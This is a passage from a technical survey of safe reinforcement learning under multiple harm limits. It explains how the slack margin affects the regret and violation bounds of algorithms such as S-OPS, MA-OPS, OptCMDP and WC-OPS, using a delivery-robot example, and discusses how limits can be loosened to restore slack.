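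Their algorithm, S-OPS (Safe Optimistic Policy Search), allows rewards to change arbitrarily between episodes, while costs follow a fixed distribution. In each episode, it

1. chooses a promising policy that would satisfy the limits if costs were at the low end of what the data allow;
2. computes w_i, the highest expected cost that this policy might impose on person i, given the data;
3. runs the known safe policy with probability λ, and the new one otherwise.

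Let β_i be the safe policy's cost to person i, or an upper bound on it. If some w_i exceeds the limit b_i, then λ is the largest value of

(w_i − b_i)/(w_i − β_i)

over the people for whom it does. Everyone's expected cost is then at most λβ_i + (1 − λ)w_i, which is no more than b_i. The new policy can be unsafe on its own, since the guarantee applies to the mixture.

The baseline margin determines how much the learner can explore. Suppose the limits in the two-route problem are 0.6 and the known safe policy takes route A with probability 0.42. At first, w_i is 1 for both people, so the formula gives 0.4/0.58 ≈ 0.69 for the person beside A and 0.4/0.42 ≈ 0.95 for the person beside B. The second value limits the robot to trying a new policy in about 5% of episodes. If the known policy took each route with probability 0.5, leaving a margin of 0.1 for each person, the robot could try a new policy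 in 20% of episodes.

The original analysis of S-OPS gave regret of order √T/ρ₀² for margins below 1. Zuo and Stradi improve this to √T/ρ₀ without changing how the algorithm mixes policies. The learner must run the baseline more often when it is uncertain about a new policy, but each run of the new policy reduces that uncertainty. The earlier proof counted the uncertainty in full in every episode, even when the new policy was unlikely to run. Weighting it by the probability of running the new policy removes one factor of 1/ρ₀.

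### MA-OPS: finding a better baseline

Zuo and Stradi's paper introduces MA-OPS (Margin-Adaptive Optimistic Policy Search), which first searches for a baseline with a larger margin and then runs S-OPS from that baseline.

During the search, MA-OPS does not use rewards. Its optimistic estimate of ρ is the largest margin that any policy could have, given the data so far. The policy that would achieve this margin becomes the candidate, and MA-OPS computes a pessimistic margin for it, the smallest margin it might have. If ρ₀ is at least half the optimistic estimate, the search ends and the learner keeps its original baseline. If the candidate's pessimistic margin is at least half the optimistic estimate, the search ends and the candidate becomes the new baseline. Otherwise, MA-OPS mixes the candidate with the original safe policy, as S-OPS does, until it has run the candidate once and can update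 its estimates. When the search ends, the baseline has a margin of at least ρ/2.

The length of the search depends on the gap between the optimistic and pessimistic estimates. While the search continues, the gap is more than ρ/2. But as data accumulate, the gaps over n runs of candidate policies add up to at most order √n. Both statements can hold only while n is at most of order 1/ρ², by which time the gaps total at most order 1/ρ. Before each candidate runs, the learner expects to run the baseline at most gap/ρ₀ times. The whole search therefore takes on the order of

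1/(ρ₀ρ)

episodes, and every one of them respects the limits. Leaving out factors that depend on H, S and A, the total regret of MA-OPS is of order

√T/ρ + 1/(ρ₀ρ).

The bound depends on the number of people, m, only through logarithms. If rewards are fixed, averaging the policies from a long enough run also gives a strictly feasible final policy. For small ε, this takes on the order of 1/(ε²ρ²) episodes, again with no factor that is a power of m, provided the town has a safe policy to start from.

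With ρ = 0.1, ρ₀ = 0.02 and a million episodes, the S-OPS bound is about 50,000 and the MA-OPS bound is about 10,500, including 500 for the search. If ρ₀ and ρ are both 0.001, no better baseline exists, and the second term, which covers the search, is on the order of a million episodes by itself. The first term is 1,000√T, which is larger than T until T reaches a million. A robot that makes 1,000 trips a day would take almost three years to make a million trips.

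### Why a safe learner cannot do much better

Zuo and Stradi prove that both terms are unavoidable, up to logarithmic factors. Each of their two constructions has one limit, three actions and single-step episodes. One of the actions is the known baseline, which has a margin of ρ₀.

The first construction accounts for √T/ρ. The best action has a cost either exactly at the limit or 1/(8√T) above it, a difference too small to detect reliably in T episodes. Another action is ρ below the limit but loses half a unit of reward. To be safe in the worse case, the learner must put probability of roughly 1/(8ρ√T) on the less rewarding actions in every episode. Because it cannot tell the cases apart, it usually does the same in the better case. Over T episodes, the regret is at least √T/(32ρ), with probability close to three-quarters. For a slack of 0.001 and a million episodes, that is about 31,000.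 The upper bound is in the millions even before its other factors, so the bounds match in rate but not in constants.

The second construction accounts for 1/(ρ₀ρ). The baseline earns nothing and the other two actions both earn 1. One of these is ρ below the limit and the other 2ρ above it, but the learner does not know which is which. A mixture that is safe either way can give the two rewarding actions a total probability of at most

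2ρ₀/(ρ + 2ρ₀).

With ρ = 0.1 and ρ₀ = 0.001, this is about 2%. The learner needs on the order of 1/ρ² observations of the actions to tell them apart. When ρ₀ is much smaller than ρ, it gets one such observation about every ρ/(2ρ₀) episodes, so the wait is on the order of 1/(ρ₀ρ) episodes. During that time, it mostly runs the baseline and earns almost no reward.

Stradi and colleagues had already shown that the √T/ρ term applies to any algorithm whose total positive violation grows more slowly than √T, even if it allows some violation. Both constructions need only one limit, and the upper bound contains m only in logarithms, so adding people affects the rate in this setting almost entirely through ρ and ρ₀.

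### When nobody knows a safe policy

If a strictly safe policy exists but the learner isn't given one, the learner has to break limits while it searches. CV-OPS (Constant Violation Optimistic Policy Search), also by Stradi and colleagues, confines the violations to this search. It sets two learning algorithms against each other. One searches for policies with little violation, and the other searches for the limit those policies break most. This resembles the designer-opponent game that defines the slack. Once CV-OPS finds a policy with enough margin, it passes that policy to S-OPS as the baseline.

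The total positive violation is of order 1/ρ⁴, however long the run. The comparison below uses the rates from Zuo and Stradi for margins of at most 1. The last column assumes ρ = 0.1, ρ₀ = 0.02 and a million episodes, and omits all other factors.

| Algorithm | Known safe policy | Regret | Positive violation | Regret in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-OPS | yes | √T/ρ₀ | 0 | 50,000 |
| MA-OPS | yes | √T/ρ + 1/(ρ₀ρ) | 0 | 10,500 |
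| CV-OPS | no | √T/ρ² + 1/ρ⁴ | 1/ρ⁴ | 110,000 |

A bound that does not depend on T can still be too large to be useful. The factor 1/ρ⁴ is 10,000 at ρ = 0.1 and 10¹² at ρ = 0.001. A robot that exceeded a limit by one unit on each of its 1,000 daily trips would take more than two million years to accumulate 10¹² units of violation. If ρ falls as 1/m, the bound grows as m⁴.

The exponent of four is probably not necessary. Suppose a learner ran the MA-OPS search without a baseline, using each candidate policy directly. A candidate breaks any limit by at most the gap between its two margin estimates, and these gaps add up to order 1/ρ. The lemmas in Zuo and Stradi's paper therefore appear to imply a total violation of order 1/ρ for this variant, though the paper does not analyse it.

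### What becomes impossible at zero slack

With zero slack, a learner cannot tighten all the limits even slightly, because no policy would satisfy them. Other methods cannot guarantee a policy that meets every limit either, even if they may break limits during training. Suppose the harm from each trip is random, with an average of 0.8 on both routes, and both residents have limits of 0.4. The robot then has to take route A exactly half the time. If the averages are instead 0.82 beside A and about 0.781 beside B, it has to take route A about 48.8% of the time, so no policy is safe in both problems. The second problem's averages can be as close to 0.8 as we like, so no finite amount of data is enough to distinguish every such pair.

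Even if the learner is given a safe policy, at zero slack that policy leaves at least one person exactly at their limit, so β_i = b_i for that person. The mixing formula then gives λ = 1 for any new policy that might exceed this person's limit, so the learner can never try it. If the safe policy earns less than the best permitted one, regret may grow in proportion to T.

These obstacles come from uncertainty about the transitions and costs. A town that knows both exactly can solve the linear programme even at zero slack. If the town has to learn them, a slack ρ of about 1/√T is nearly as bad as none over T episodes, because the lower bound √T/(32ρ) is then about T/32, a fixed share of the reward.

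## Which algorithms do without the slack assumption, and what do they give up?

A learner can avoid dependence on ρ by treating a policy as permitted until the data rule it out. It then needs neither a margin to cover its estimation errors nor a ceiling on its Lagrange multipliers. However, it exceeds some people's limits while learning, by amounts that shrink as data accumulate. Other methods allow the final policy to exceed the limits slightly, or guarantee good rewards only relative to a weaker benchmark.

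### OptCMDP: planning as if harm were low

Efroni and colleagues analysed this optimistic approach alongside their primal-dual algorithms. Before each episode, their algorithm OptCMDP

1. averages the rewards, costs and transitions it has observed for each state, action and step;
2. subtracts a confidence bonus u from each average cost and adds one to each average reward, where u is roughly 1/√n after n observations;
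3. works out which transition probabilities are consistent with the data;
4. chooses a policy, and transition probabilities from that range, to give the highest reward that keeps everyone's lowered cost within the limit.

With high probability, no lowered cost is above the true cost, so every policy that truly satisfies the limits also satisfies them in the optimistic problem. This holds even at zero slack, when there may be only one such policy. The best permitted policy q* is therefore always a candidate, and the learner chooses another policy only if its optimistic reward is at least as high. The reward the learner loses in an episode is at most the amount by which it overestimates the chosen policy's reward.

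The bound on violations is just as direct. Suppose for simplicity that the learner knows the transitions. The true cost is then at most the lowered cost plus 2u, and the chosen policy keeps the lowered cost within the limit. Hence, for every person i,

c_i·q_t − b_i ≤ 2u_t·q_t.

The right-hand side is never negative, so it also bounds the positive part of the excess. This bound is the same for every person because the bonus depends only on how often the agent has tried each action.

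The √T rate comes from summing the bonuses. Over n visits to the same state, action and step, they sum to about 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n, which is less than 2√n. There are SAH combinations of state, action and step, and the agent makes HT visits, so the total is at most 2√(SAH · HT) = 2H√(SAT). Uncertainty about transitions adds another term of order √T. Efroni and colleagues' bounds on positive violation, and on a version of regret that counts only episodes with a shortfall, are both of order √T with no factor of 1/ρ. The proof doesn't use duality, so the designer doesn't have to choose a range for the Lagrange multipliers.

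In the two-route problem with limits of 0.5 and 0.5, the slack is zero and only p = 0.5 is safe. If the robot has to learn how much harm a trip causes, and its bonus is 0.1 for both routes, it plans as if each trip caused 0.9 units of harm. It therefore takes route A with probability 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.556 and exceeds the limit of the person beside A by 0.056. With a bonus of 0.01, the excess is about 0.005. If the bonus is 1/√n after n trips on a route, the excesses add up to about 1,400 units over a million trips. A primal-dual robot that alternated between always taking A and always taking B would accumulate about 250,000 units of excess over the same number of trips.

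However, the excess falls only on the person beside A, and on every trip, because route A earns the reward. About half of it comes in the first quarter of the run. More slack would not help this person either. With limits of 0.6 and a bonus of 0.1, the robot takes route A with probability 0.667, 0.067 over the limit.

### What a little violation buys

These bounds are consistent with the lower bound of order √T/ρ on regret, because that lower bound applies only to algorithms whose positive violation grows more slowly than √T, and OptCMDP's bound on positive violation is of order √T.

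In Zuo and Stradi's hard example, the best action may exceed the limit by 1/(8√T), which is too little to detect reliably. A safe learner has to hedge against this in every episode, while an optimistic learner takes the best action. If that action does exceed the limit, the total excess is √T/8, or 125 units over a million episodes, regardless of ρ. The town has to decide whether an excess this small, spread over the whole run, is acceptable for the kind of harm involved.

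### The computation

In step 4 of OptCMDP, the transition probabilities are also variables, so the problem is not a linear programme in the occupancy measure. Efroni and colleagues make it linear by using a separate variable for each combination of step, state, action and next state. Each variable is the probability that, at that step, the agent is in that state, takes that action and moves to that next state. This requires S²AH variables. With 50 junctions, four directions and 20 steps, that is 200,000, compared with 4,000 for the ordinary programme.

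The OptCMDP-bonus variant uses the average observed transitions and accounts for the uncertainty about them with a larger bonus. This brings the number of variables back to SAH. The √T term in its bounds stays the same, but the term that does not grow with T becomes much larger.

Either way, the learner solves a new programme before every episode, and each person with a limit adds an inequality to it. A robot that makes 1,000 trips a day in a town of a million people would have to solve 1,000 programmes a day, each with a million of these inequalities. The solver could start with a few limits and add the ones its solution breaks, as Zhang and colleagues do for a continuum of limits, but it would still have to check everyone's cost. Efroni and colleagues expect such programmes to require too much computation when the state space is large, so they also studied primal-dual methods.

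### WC-OPS: a decision set that moves with the data

OptCMDP assumes that rewards and costs come from fixed distributions. WC-OPS (Weighted Constrained Optimistic Policy Search), from the 2026 paper by Stradi and colleagues, allows rewards to change arbitrarily and can also cope, less well, with costs that do. It starts with an occupancy measure spread evenly over all moves. In each episode, it

1. runs the policy that corresponds to its current occupancy measure, and observes the reward and everyone's cost for each state and action on the path;
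2. estimates the loss, defined as one minus the reward, for the actions it took, giving more weight to those it was unlikely to reach;
3. updates a weighted average of each person's cost for each state and action;
4. forms the decision set, which contains every occupancy measure that is consistent with the transition data and keeps everyone's estimated cost, minus a bonus, within the limit;
5. moves to the point in this set that minimises the estimated loss plus a penalty for distance from the previous occupancy measure.

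The last step is called online mirror descent, and the distance is a form of relative entropy. The penalty keeps the policy from switching abruptly to the action that has done best so far, which matters when rewards can change unpredictably.

To set the weights in step 3, WC-OPS compares each person's running total of observed cost above the limit with a threshold that grows as √t, where t is the number of episodes. Below the threshold, all observations of a state and action have equal weight, so the estimate is an ordinary average. Above it, recent observations count for more, so the decision set responds faster to whatever is pushing costs over the limit. If costs come from fixed distributions, Stradi and colleagues show by induction that the total stays below the threshold with high probability. Ordinary averages and small bonuses keep the violation low in the first t − 1 episodes, so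 the weights stay equal in episode t, and the same argument applies to the next episode.

With equal weights, the analysis closely resembles that of OptCMDP. The decision set always contains every truly safe policy, and the excess in each episode is at most twice the bonus plus the transition error. Regret, signed violation and positive violation are all of order √T, even at ρ = 0. PDB-PS guarantees only T^(3/4) when the slack is too small.

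### The number of people enters through a logarithm

The regret bound for WC-OPS does not contain m at all. The bound on positive violation after t episodes is

18·H·S·√(2tA · ln(2mTSA/δ)),

where δ sets the probability that the guarantee fails. The number of people appears because all of their cost estimates have to be accurate at once. With more estimates, it is more likely that at least one is far off, so the bonuses have to be slightly wider.

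With a million episodes, 50 state-action pairs and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 21.4 for one person and 28.3 for 1,000 people. The bound grows with the square root of the logarithm, so it is about 15% larger for 1,000 people than for one, and 28% larger for a million.

The constants in the WC-OPS bound are also moderate enough to make it useful in small problems. For the two-route problem, which has two states (counting the end of the trip), two actions and one step, the bound falls below 0.4 per trip after about 620,000 trips, or less than two years at 1,000 trips a day. The corresponding calculation for PDB-PS gave more than 10²⁴ trips, and that bound covers only signed violation. However, the WC-OPS bound is proportional to the number of states, so it soon becomes uninformative as the problem grows. With ten states and five actions, it takes about 7.6 million episodes just to fall below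 the largest possible excess.

The weak dependence on m also assumes that the learner observes everyone's harm at every step. If the town could measure only one randomly chosen resident per trip, each person's cost estimate would use m times fewer observations, and the bonuses would be √m times as wide, or about 32 times as wide for 1,000 people.

Very strict limits can still require many trips, even when the bound doesn't contain ρ. In the town that splits 1.2 units of harm among 1,000 streets, each limit is 0.0012, so an average excess of 0.01 per trip would be more than eight times the limit. If the excess falls as 1/√T, it takes about 70 million trips to reach a tenth of the limit, even ignoring constants and the number of streets.

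### The experiments

Stradi and colleagues tested WC-OPS on small synthetic problems, repeating each experiment about ten times. Where rewards and costs came from fixed distributions, each observation was one of two values, drawn at random. WC-OPS had about the same regret as OptCMDP and less than OptPrimalDual-CMDP. It broke the limits significantly less than both in one experiment, but in another all three were similar.

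When rewards could change but costs could not, WC-OPS had lower regret than OptCMDP and similar constraint violation. When both could change, WC-OPS did significantly better on reward than a greedy method that plans with plain averages and no bonuses, and about as well on violation.

These results fit the theory, but they do not test its main prediction about slack, because Stradi and colleagues describe no experiment that varies ρ or the number of limits while holding the rest of the problem fixed. OptPrimalDual-CMDP's higher regret could come from the factor of 1/ρ in its bound, or from its slow, incremental updates, which would increase regret at any level of slack.

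### When costs change arbitrarily, the slack returns

WC-OPS keeps signed violation to order √T, with no factor of 1/ρ, even when costs can change arbitrarily between episodes. The proof is by contradiction. If the running total climbed well above the threshold, the weights on recent observations would be large throughout the climb. The cost estimates would then closely follow recent costs, and the decision set would exclude the harmful policies before the total could climb much further. This argument covers only signed violation.

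The slack still determines the reward guarantee, which is a fraction

ρ/(1 + ρ)

of what the best policy could earn without any limits, minus a term of order √T. Here ρ is the stricter slack from the same paper, which takes the worst state and action instead of an average. For the two-route problem with limits of 0.6 it is −0.4, so the theorem guarantees no reward at all.

If the robot may also stay in its depot, where it never harms anyone, the strict slack is 0.6 and the fraction is 0.6/1.6, or 37.5%. One resident with a limit of 0.001 would reduce the fraction to 0.1%, because the slack cannot exceed the smallest limit. The fraction for PDB-PS is similar, but it is measured against the best policy that satisfies the limits on average. WC-OPS is measured against a benchmark that is at least as demanding, but its definition of slack is stricter.

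### Relaxed feasibility: making slack by loosening the limits

Under relaxed feasibility, the learner can use part of the tolerance ε to create slack. Liu and colleagues loosen their single limit by ε/2, and Buckley and colleagues loosen all m limits by 3ε/8. Loosening any feasible problem by τ gives it a slack of at least τ. The optimal multipliers of the loosened problem therefore add up to at most H/τ, which is 2H/ε for Liu and colleagues. The designer can compute this bound without knowing anything about ρ.

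A high upper limit on the multipliers affects only the computation here, although it would normally weaken the guarantee. The learner adjusts the multipliers inside an estimated model, so it can repeat the adjustment as often as it likes without new data. Liu and colleagues use on the order of H⁴/ε⁴ adjustments before each episode. Buckley and colleagues need a number of adjustments proportional to m²/ε⁴, so a thousandfold increase in population requires a million times as many.

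The learner loosens the limits instead of tightening them, so the amount of data it needs no longer depends on ρ. The best permitted policy still satisfies the loosened limits, so loosening them loses no reward, and errors of order ε are small enough. Strict feasibility requires errors of order ερ/H. Liu and colleagues' algorithm needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes, which matches the lower bound for problems without limits.

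In the two-route problem with limits of 0.5 and ε = 0.05, loosening by ε/2 allows p to rise to 0.525. The robot earns more by using this allowance because route A has the higher reward. The excess for OptCMDP shrinks over time, but if a town keeps this returned policy, the robot will continue to pass the house beside A an average of 25 more times per 1,000 trips than the limit allows.

The tolerance also has to be small compared with the limits. In the town with 1,000 streets, ε = 0.1 would allow a resident an expected harm of 0.1012, which is 84 times the limit of 0.0012. A tolerance of a tenth of the limit is 0.00012, which makes 1/ε² about 69 million. If the limits and the tolerance both shrink as 1/m, 1/ε² grows as m². Relaxed feasibility removes ρ from the formula, but in a town that splits a fixed budget, the shrinking ε causes much of the same growth.

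### Linear or logarithmic in the number of people?

Buckley and colleagues' bound for relaxed feasibility is proportional to m. In *Learning with Safety Constraints*, HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2021) had already proved bounds that grow only with the logarithm of m. They assume that some policy satisfies all the limits, but not that any policy does so with slack.

| Source | How it gathers data | Number of limits | Sufficient data, without constants |
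|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | episodes | 1 | SAH³/ε² episodes |
| Buckley and colleagues | simulator, discounted | m | m·SA/((1−γ)³ε²) samples |
| HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues | simulator | m | S²AH³·log(m)/ε² samples |
| HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues | episodes | m | S²AH²·log(m)/ε² episodes |

The last row differs slightly from the first in that it gives a bound on the number of episodes, anywhere in the run, in which the learner's current policy misses the target.

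HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues assume the rewards and costs are known and learn only the transitions. Their simulator-based algorithm samples every state and action equally often and then, like OptCMDP, searches over all transition probabilities that fit the data. Without this search, a tiny error could leave the estimated problem with no solution. At zero slack, for example, slightly overestimating how often the agent reaches a harmful state can rule out every policy.

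The dependence on m differs because of the proofs. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues make the model accurate enough to predict any cost under any policy, as the cruder method for strict feasibility does, and this introduces the same extra factor of S. More people then add only a logarithm. Buckley and colleagues avoid the extra S by considering only the policies their algorithm could produce, but they have to cover every combination of multipliers, which introduces the factor of m.

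Which bound is lower depends on whether there are more people or more states. With 50 states and 1,000 people, the factor of m in one bound is 20 times the extra factor of S in the other, ignoring logarithms. Buckley and colleagues name a logarithmic bound as a goal for future work. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues have power grids and communication networks in mind, where every link or data flow may have its own limit.

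For 50 states, four actions, 20 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, their full formula gives about 30 trillion samples for one limit and 42 trillion for 1,000 limits. The increase is modest, but both figures are far too large to be practical.

The experiments needed far fewer samples. They used grids of nine or 25 squares, each grid with one limit, and averaged 25 runs. One grid had a limit of zero on visits to a "bad" square, so the slack was zero, since it can't exceed the smallest limit. Both the simulator-based and the episode-based algorithm reached the optimal reward in runs of at most about 7,000 samples. This is direct evidence that optimistic planning can work at zero slack, though only for one person's limit in a tiny problem.

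### CRPO: switching instead of pricing

Constraint-rectified policy optimisation (CRPO), which Xu, Liang and Lan introduced in 2021, uses no multipliers. Buckley and colleagues describe it as updating only the policy and guaranteeing global optimality. At each update, it checks the estimated costs. If every limit holds to within a tolerance τ, it takes a step to raise the reward. Otherwise, it takes a step to lower the cost to one person whose limit the policy breaks.

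A simplified version of this rule, which knows the costs exactly and changes the occupancy measure directly, shows why switching does not require slack. Over T updates, standard step rules keep the total advantage of q* over the learner, measured at each update by whatever that update tries to improve, below R√T for some constant R. At a reward step, this advantage is the reward shortfall. At a cost step, it is more than τ, because q* satisfies the limit and the current policy exceeds it by more than τ. Hence

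(total shortfall at reward steps) + τ · (number of cost steps) ≤ R√T.

We now set τ = 2R/√T. The updates cannot all be cost steps, because the left-hand side would then be at least 2R√T. If at least half are cost steps, the second term alone is at least R√T, so the policies at reward steps earn at least q* on average. If fewer than half are cost steps, there are more than T/2 reward steps, and the policies at those steps fall short of q* by less than 2R/√T on average. A random choice among the policies at reward steps is therefore within 2R/√T of the best reward and of every limit. The argument does not involve ρ and works for any number of people.

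This is again relaxed feasibility, and the rule discards the policies from cost steps, which may have broken limits by more than τ. If each cost step targets the largest excess, the same inequality bounds the total excess at cost steps by (1 + 2Λ)R√T, where Λ is the smallest possible sum of optimal multipliers. Λ is 1 in the two-route problem, even at zero slack, but it can be in the hundreds when a tiny increase in harm earns a large reward, and the learner may then do much more harm during training. The algorithm needs no upper bound on the multipliers, but this bound on violation still depends on them.

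### A price set by past violations

A contextual bandit is a one-step decision problem in which the learner sees some information, the context, before it acts. For example, the robot might see the weather and the day's traffic before choosing a route. *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts* (Sarkar and Sinha, 2026) studies a single limit and lets the contexts arrive in any order. Given the context, rewards and costs still come from fixed distributions.

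The paper's algorithm keeps a running total Q of the observed cost above the limit. In each round, a prediction model estimates the reward and cost of every action, and the algorithm scores each action by its predicted reward minus a weight times its predicted cost. It usually picks an action with a high score but sometimes tries others to gather data. In the basic version, the weight is 2Q/V for a constant V of order √T. The paper calls this scheme a reduction because any method for bandits without limits that works from such predictions could in principle choose the actions.

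The price has no ceiling, so the designer does not need to know ρ. But the price rises only when the learner breaks the limit. With V = 1,000, Q must reach 500 before the price is 1. In the earlier two-action problem where the correct price is 500, the harmful action exceeds the limit by only 0.001, so after a million rounds Q is at most about 1,000 and the price at most about 2. The learner would take the harmful action nearly every time, and its total violation of about 1,000 would still be of order √T.

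In general, Sarkar and Sinha guarantee regret and signed violation of order T^(3/4), the same rate as PDB-PS without enough slack. The exponent comes from their main inequality, which bounds Q²/V plus the regret. When the learner breaks the limit, it may earn more than the benchmark, so the regret can be as low as −2T. Q² can then be of order TV, which makes Q of order T^(3/4). If the learner's average regret over the run is not negative, the same inequality gives √T for both regret and signed violation.

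They also obtain the faster √T rate, up to logarithmic factors, by changing the benchmark to policies that never take an action whose cost exceeds the limit. This benchmark can be much weaker. If only the person beside route A has a limit, of 0.6, and every trip along A causes one unit of harm, the new benchmark always takes route B and earns nothing, while the best policy that satisfies the limit in expectation earns 0.6.

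The scheme does not need slack, but slack improves its violation bound. If the benchmark keeps a margin of ρ in every round, the running violation averaged over all rounds is of order √T/ρ, while the regret bound stays of order T^(3/4). The scheme can handle far more contexts than a table of states could, because its bounds depend on the accuracy of the prediction model instead of the number of contexts. But it does not cover problems in which an action affects later states, and a town would have to extend it to keep a running total for each resident instead of a single total.

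### The limits still have to be compatible

Algorithms that drop the slack assumption allow ρ = 0, but they still assume that some policy meets every limit. If the limits conflict (ρ < 0), no policy meets them all, so regret has no benchmark and at least one person's violation must grow in proportion to T.

An optimistic learner may take a long time to discover this. With limits of 0.4 on both routes, the slack is −0.1. The robot plans as if each trip caused 1 − u units of harm, so it can find a policy as long as 1 − u is at most 0.8, the sum of the limits. If u is 1/√n, the programme has no solution once the robot has made more than 25 trips on each route, and OptCMDP has no policy to run next. With limits of 0.499, this happens only after 250,000 trips on each route.

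Under relaxed feasibility, a small conflict between limits can go permanently undetected. Loosening every limit by ε/2 makes the problem solvable whenever ρ is at least −ε/2, so a learner with ε = 0.05 would return a policy for limits of 0.499 without indicating that they are incompatible.

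## How can slack be measured and restored when limits are set?

A town that knows its streets and the harm each trip causes can compute the slack before the robot makes any trips. It solves the linear programme behind the dual formula for ρ, which maximises s subject to c_i·q + s ≤ b_i for every person i and the usual conditions on the occupancy measure q. The largest s is ρ, which may be negative, and the corresponding q gives a policy that attains this slack. The programme has one more variable than the original problem and the same number of constraints.

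In the two-route problem with limits of 0.6, the inequalities are p + s ≤ 0.6 and (1 − p) + s ≤ 0.6, and the largest s is again 0.1, at p = 0.5. A solver also returns a dual value for each inequality, which is the rate at which the largest s rises as that limit loosens. Here both values are 0.5. They are the weights from the dual formula, and the people with positive weights are those whose limits conflict. If a second person beside route A has a limit of 0.8, that person's weight is zero.

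If ten people beside A all have the same limit of 0.6, the solver may put A's whole weight on one of them, even though loosening that one limit changes nothing. The town should therefore solve the programme again after each change.

When both limits are 0.4, the slack is s = −0.1. The smallest equal loosening that makes the limits compatible is 0.1, which leaves a slack of zero. A town that wants a slack of 0.05 has to loosen both limits by 0.15.

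The same programme can be used before anyone has set a limit. With every b_i at zero, −ρ is the strictest common limit that some policy can meet, which is 0.5 for the two routes. The town can also find the strictest limit it can offer a newcomer while keeping a slack of σ. It minimises the newcomer's expected cost while leaving everyone else a margin of σ, then adds σ to the result. For example, suppose only the person beside A has a limit, of 0.6, and σ is 0.05. The robot can then take route A at most 55% of the time, so it must take route B at least 45% of the time, and the strictest limit for the person beside B is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5.

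### Estimating slack from data

When the town has to learn the costs and transitions, it can only bound ρ from above and below, for example with the optimistic and pessimistic estimates from the MA-OPS search. Zuo and Stradi compute the optimistic estimate with one linear programme and the pessimistic estimate with a further programme for each person.

For example, suppose trips on both routes cause 0.8 units of harm on average and both limits are 0.45, so that ρ is 0.05. After n trips on each route, the town knows the average to within u = 1/√n. If its estimate is exactly right, the bracket runs from 0.05 − u/2 to 0.05 + u/2. The lower end becomes positive after 100 trips on each route. After 900, it reaches half the upper end, which is when the MA-OPS search stops. With limits of 0.405, ρ is 0.005 and reaching these two points takes 10,000 and 90,000 trips. A tenfold smaller slack needs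 a hundred times the data because the error must also be ten times smaller, and it shrinks as 1/√n.

If the limits are exactly 0.4, the slack is zero, and no amount of data is enough to determine whether it is positive. If the limits are incompatible, the upper end of the interval for the slack eventually falls below zero. This takes about as much data as certifying a positive slack of the same size. For one-step problems with unknown linear constraints, Zuo and Stradi point to a method by Gangrade and colleagues that either finds an action with nearly the largest margin or detects that no action is feasible.

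Zuo and Stradi's bound on the number of exploratory episodes grows quickly with problem size. It is of order H²S²A/ρ², where S counts each state separately at each step. With 50 junctions, 20 steps, four directions and a slack of 1, the bound is 1.6 billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

Algorithms that take ρ as an input can often use a lower bound instead. Buckley and colleagues say that the slack is hard to estimate in practice and that any positive lower bound will work, though a lower one requires more samples. A bound ten times too low multiplies their sample complexity for strict feasibility by 100. Liu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints*, suggest running a known safe action for a while and measuring its margin, which is a lower bound on ρ. Overestimating the slack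 is more dangerous. Their algorithm sets each constraint's penalty weight by dividing a running total of violations by a number proportional to the assumed slack, so overestimating the slack tenfold makes the weights ten times smaller for the same violations.

### Loosening the limits

The table compares ways to repair the two-route problem with limits of 0.4. Its last two columns show the maximum expected harm each person could suffer under the new rules.

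| Remedy | New slack | Beside A | Beside B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosen both limits by 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Loosen only A's limit, by 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Replace both with an average limit of 0.4 | −0.1 | no permitted policy | no permitted policy |
| Replace both with an average limit of 0.55 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| Add a quiet mode that halves the harm of a trip | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
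| Relax the limits at a quadratic charge | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Loosening every limit by the same amount raises the slack by exactly that amount. If the amounts u_i differ, the slack rises by at most their weighted average, Σ_i w_i u_i, because the old weights still give an upper bound on the slack. Limits with zero weight can therefore stay unchanged, at least until the conflicting group changes.

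In the earlier town with 1,000 people on each street, strict limits of 0.51 beside A and 0.49 beside B reduce the slack to zero, while everyone else has a limit of 0.6. Raising just the two strict limits by 0.05 gives a slack of 0.05, the same as raising all 2,000 limits by that amount. Raising only the strict limit beside A, by 0.1, gives the same weighted average increase of 0.05. But the neighbours' limits of 0.6 are then the lowest on that street, so the slack reaches only 0.045.

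This targeted approach reduces protection for the two people who asked for the most, and it also affects their neighbours. The robot may now take route A up to 56% of the time instead of exactly 51%, so everyone beside A can suffer more harm, even though 999 of their limits have not changed.

A town could also minimize the total loosening, but the result depends on how many people live on each street. Suppose one person lives beside A and ten live beside B, all with limits of 0.4. The total loosening needed to make the limits compatible is 0.2 if only the limit of the person beside A is loosened, 1.1 if all eleven limits are loosened equally, and 2 if only the ten limits beside B are loosened. Minimizing the total therefore raises the limit of the person beside A to 0.6 and leaves everyone else's at 0.4.

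### Group averages

A limit on a group's average harm lets low harm to some members offset high harm to others. Suppose ten residents each have a limit of 0.1, and a policy causes one of them 0.55 units of expected harm and the other nine 0.05 each. The average is 0.1, so the policy satisfies a group limit of 0.1, although one resident's expected harm is 5.5 times the individual limit.

Averaging never lowers the slack, because the average of the members' margins is at least as large as the smallest. But it may not raise the slack either. In the two-route problem with limits of 0.6, the average harm is 0.5 under every policy, so an average limit of 0.6 leaves the slack at 0.1. Yet it now allows the robot to always take route A and cause the person beside it a full unit of harm. In the town that splits 1.2 units of harm among 1,000 streets, averaging likewise leaves the slack at 0.0002 but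 allows the robot to visit the same street on every trip.

In these two examples, everyone already has equal weight in the conflict, so averaging the limits doesn't change the formula for ρ. Averaging helps when a few strict people have most of the weight. In the town with the two strict limits, using one average for everyone raises the slack from zero to 0.0999 and allows the robot to take route A every time.

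Averaging the limits separately for each street gives the same slack of 0.0999 and protects people much better. Everyone on a street suffers the same expected harm, so nobody beside A can suffer more than the street's average limit of 0.59991. The person whose limit was 0.51 could suffer about 0.09 more than that, but no one else beside A can exceed their original limit. Grouping people who are harmed by the same actions is therefore much safer than grouping people whose interests conflict.

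### Less harmful actions

Adding an action cannot lower the slack unless it also adds a person with a limit, because every old policy is still available. In the table, the quiet mode raises the slack from −0.1 to 0.15 without changing either person's limit. The town accepts some other drawback, perhaps slower deliveries or a more expensive robot.

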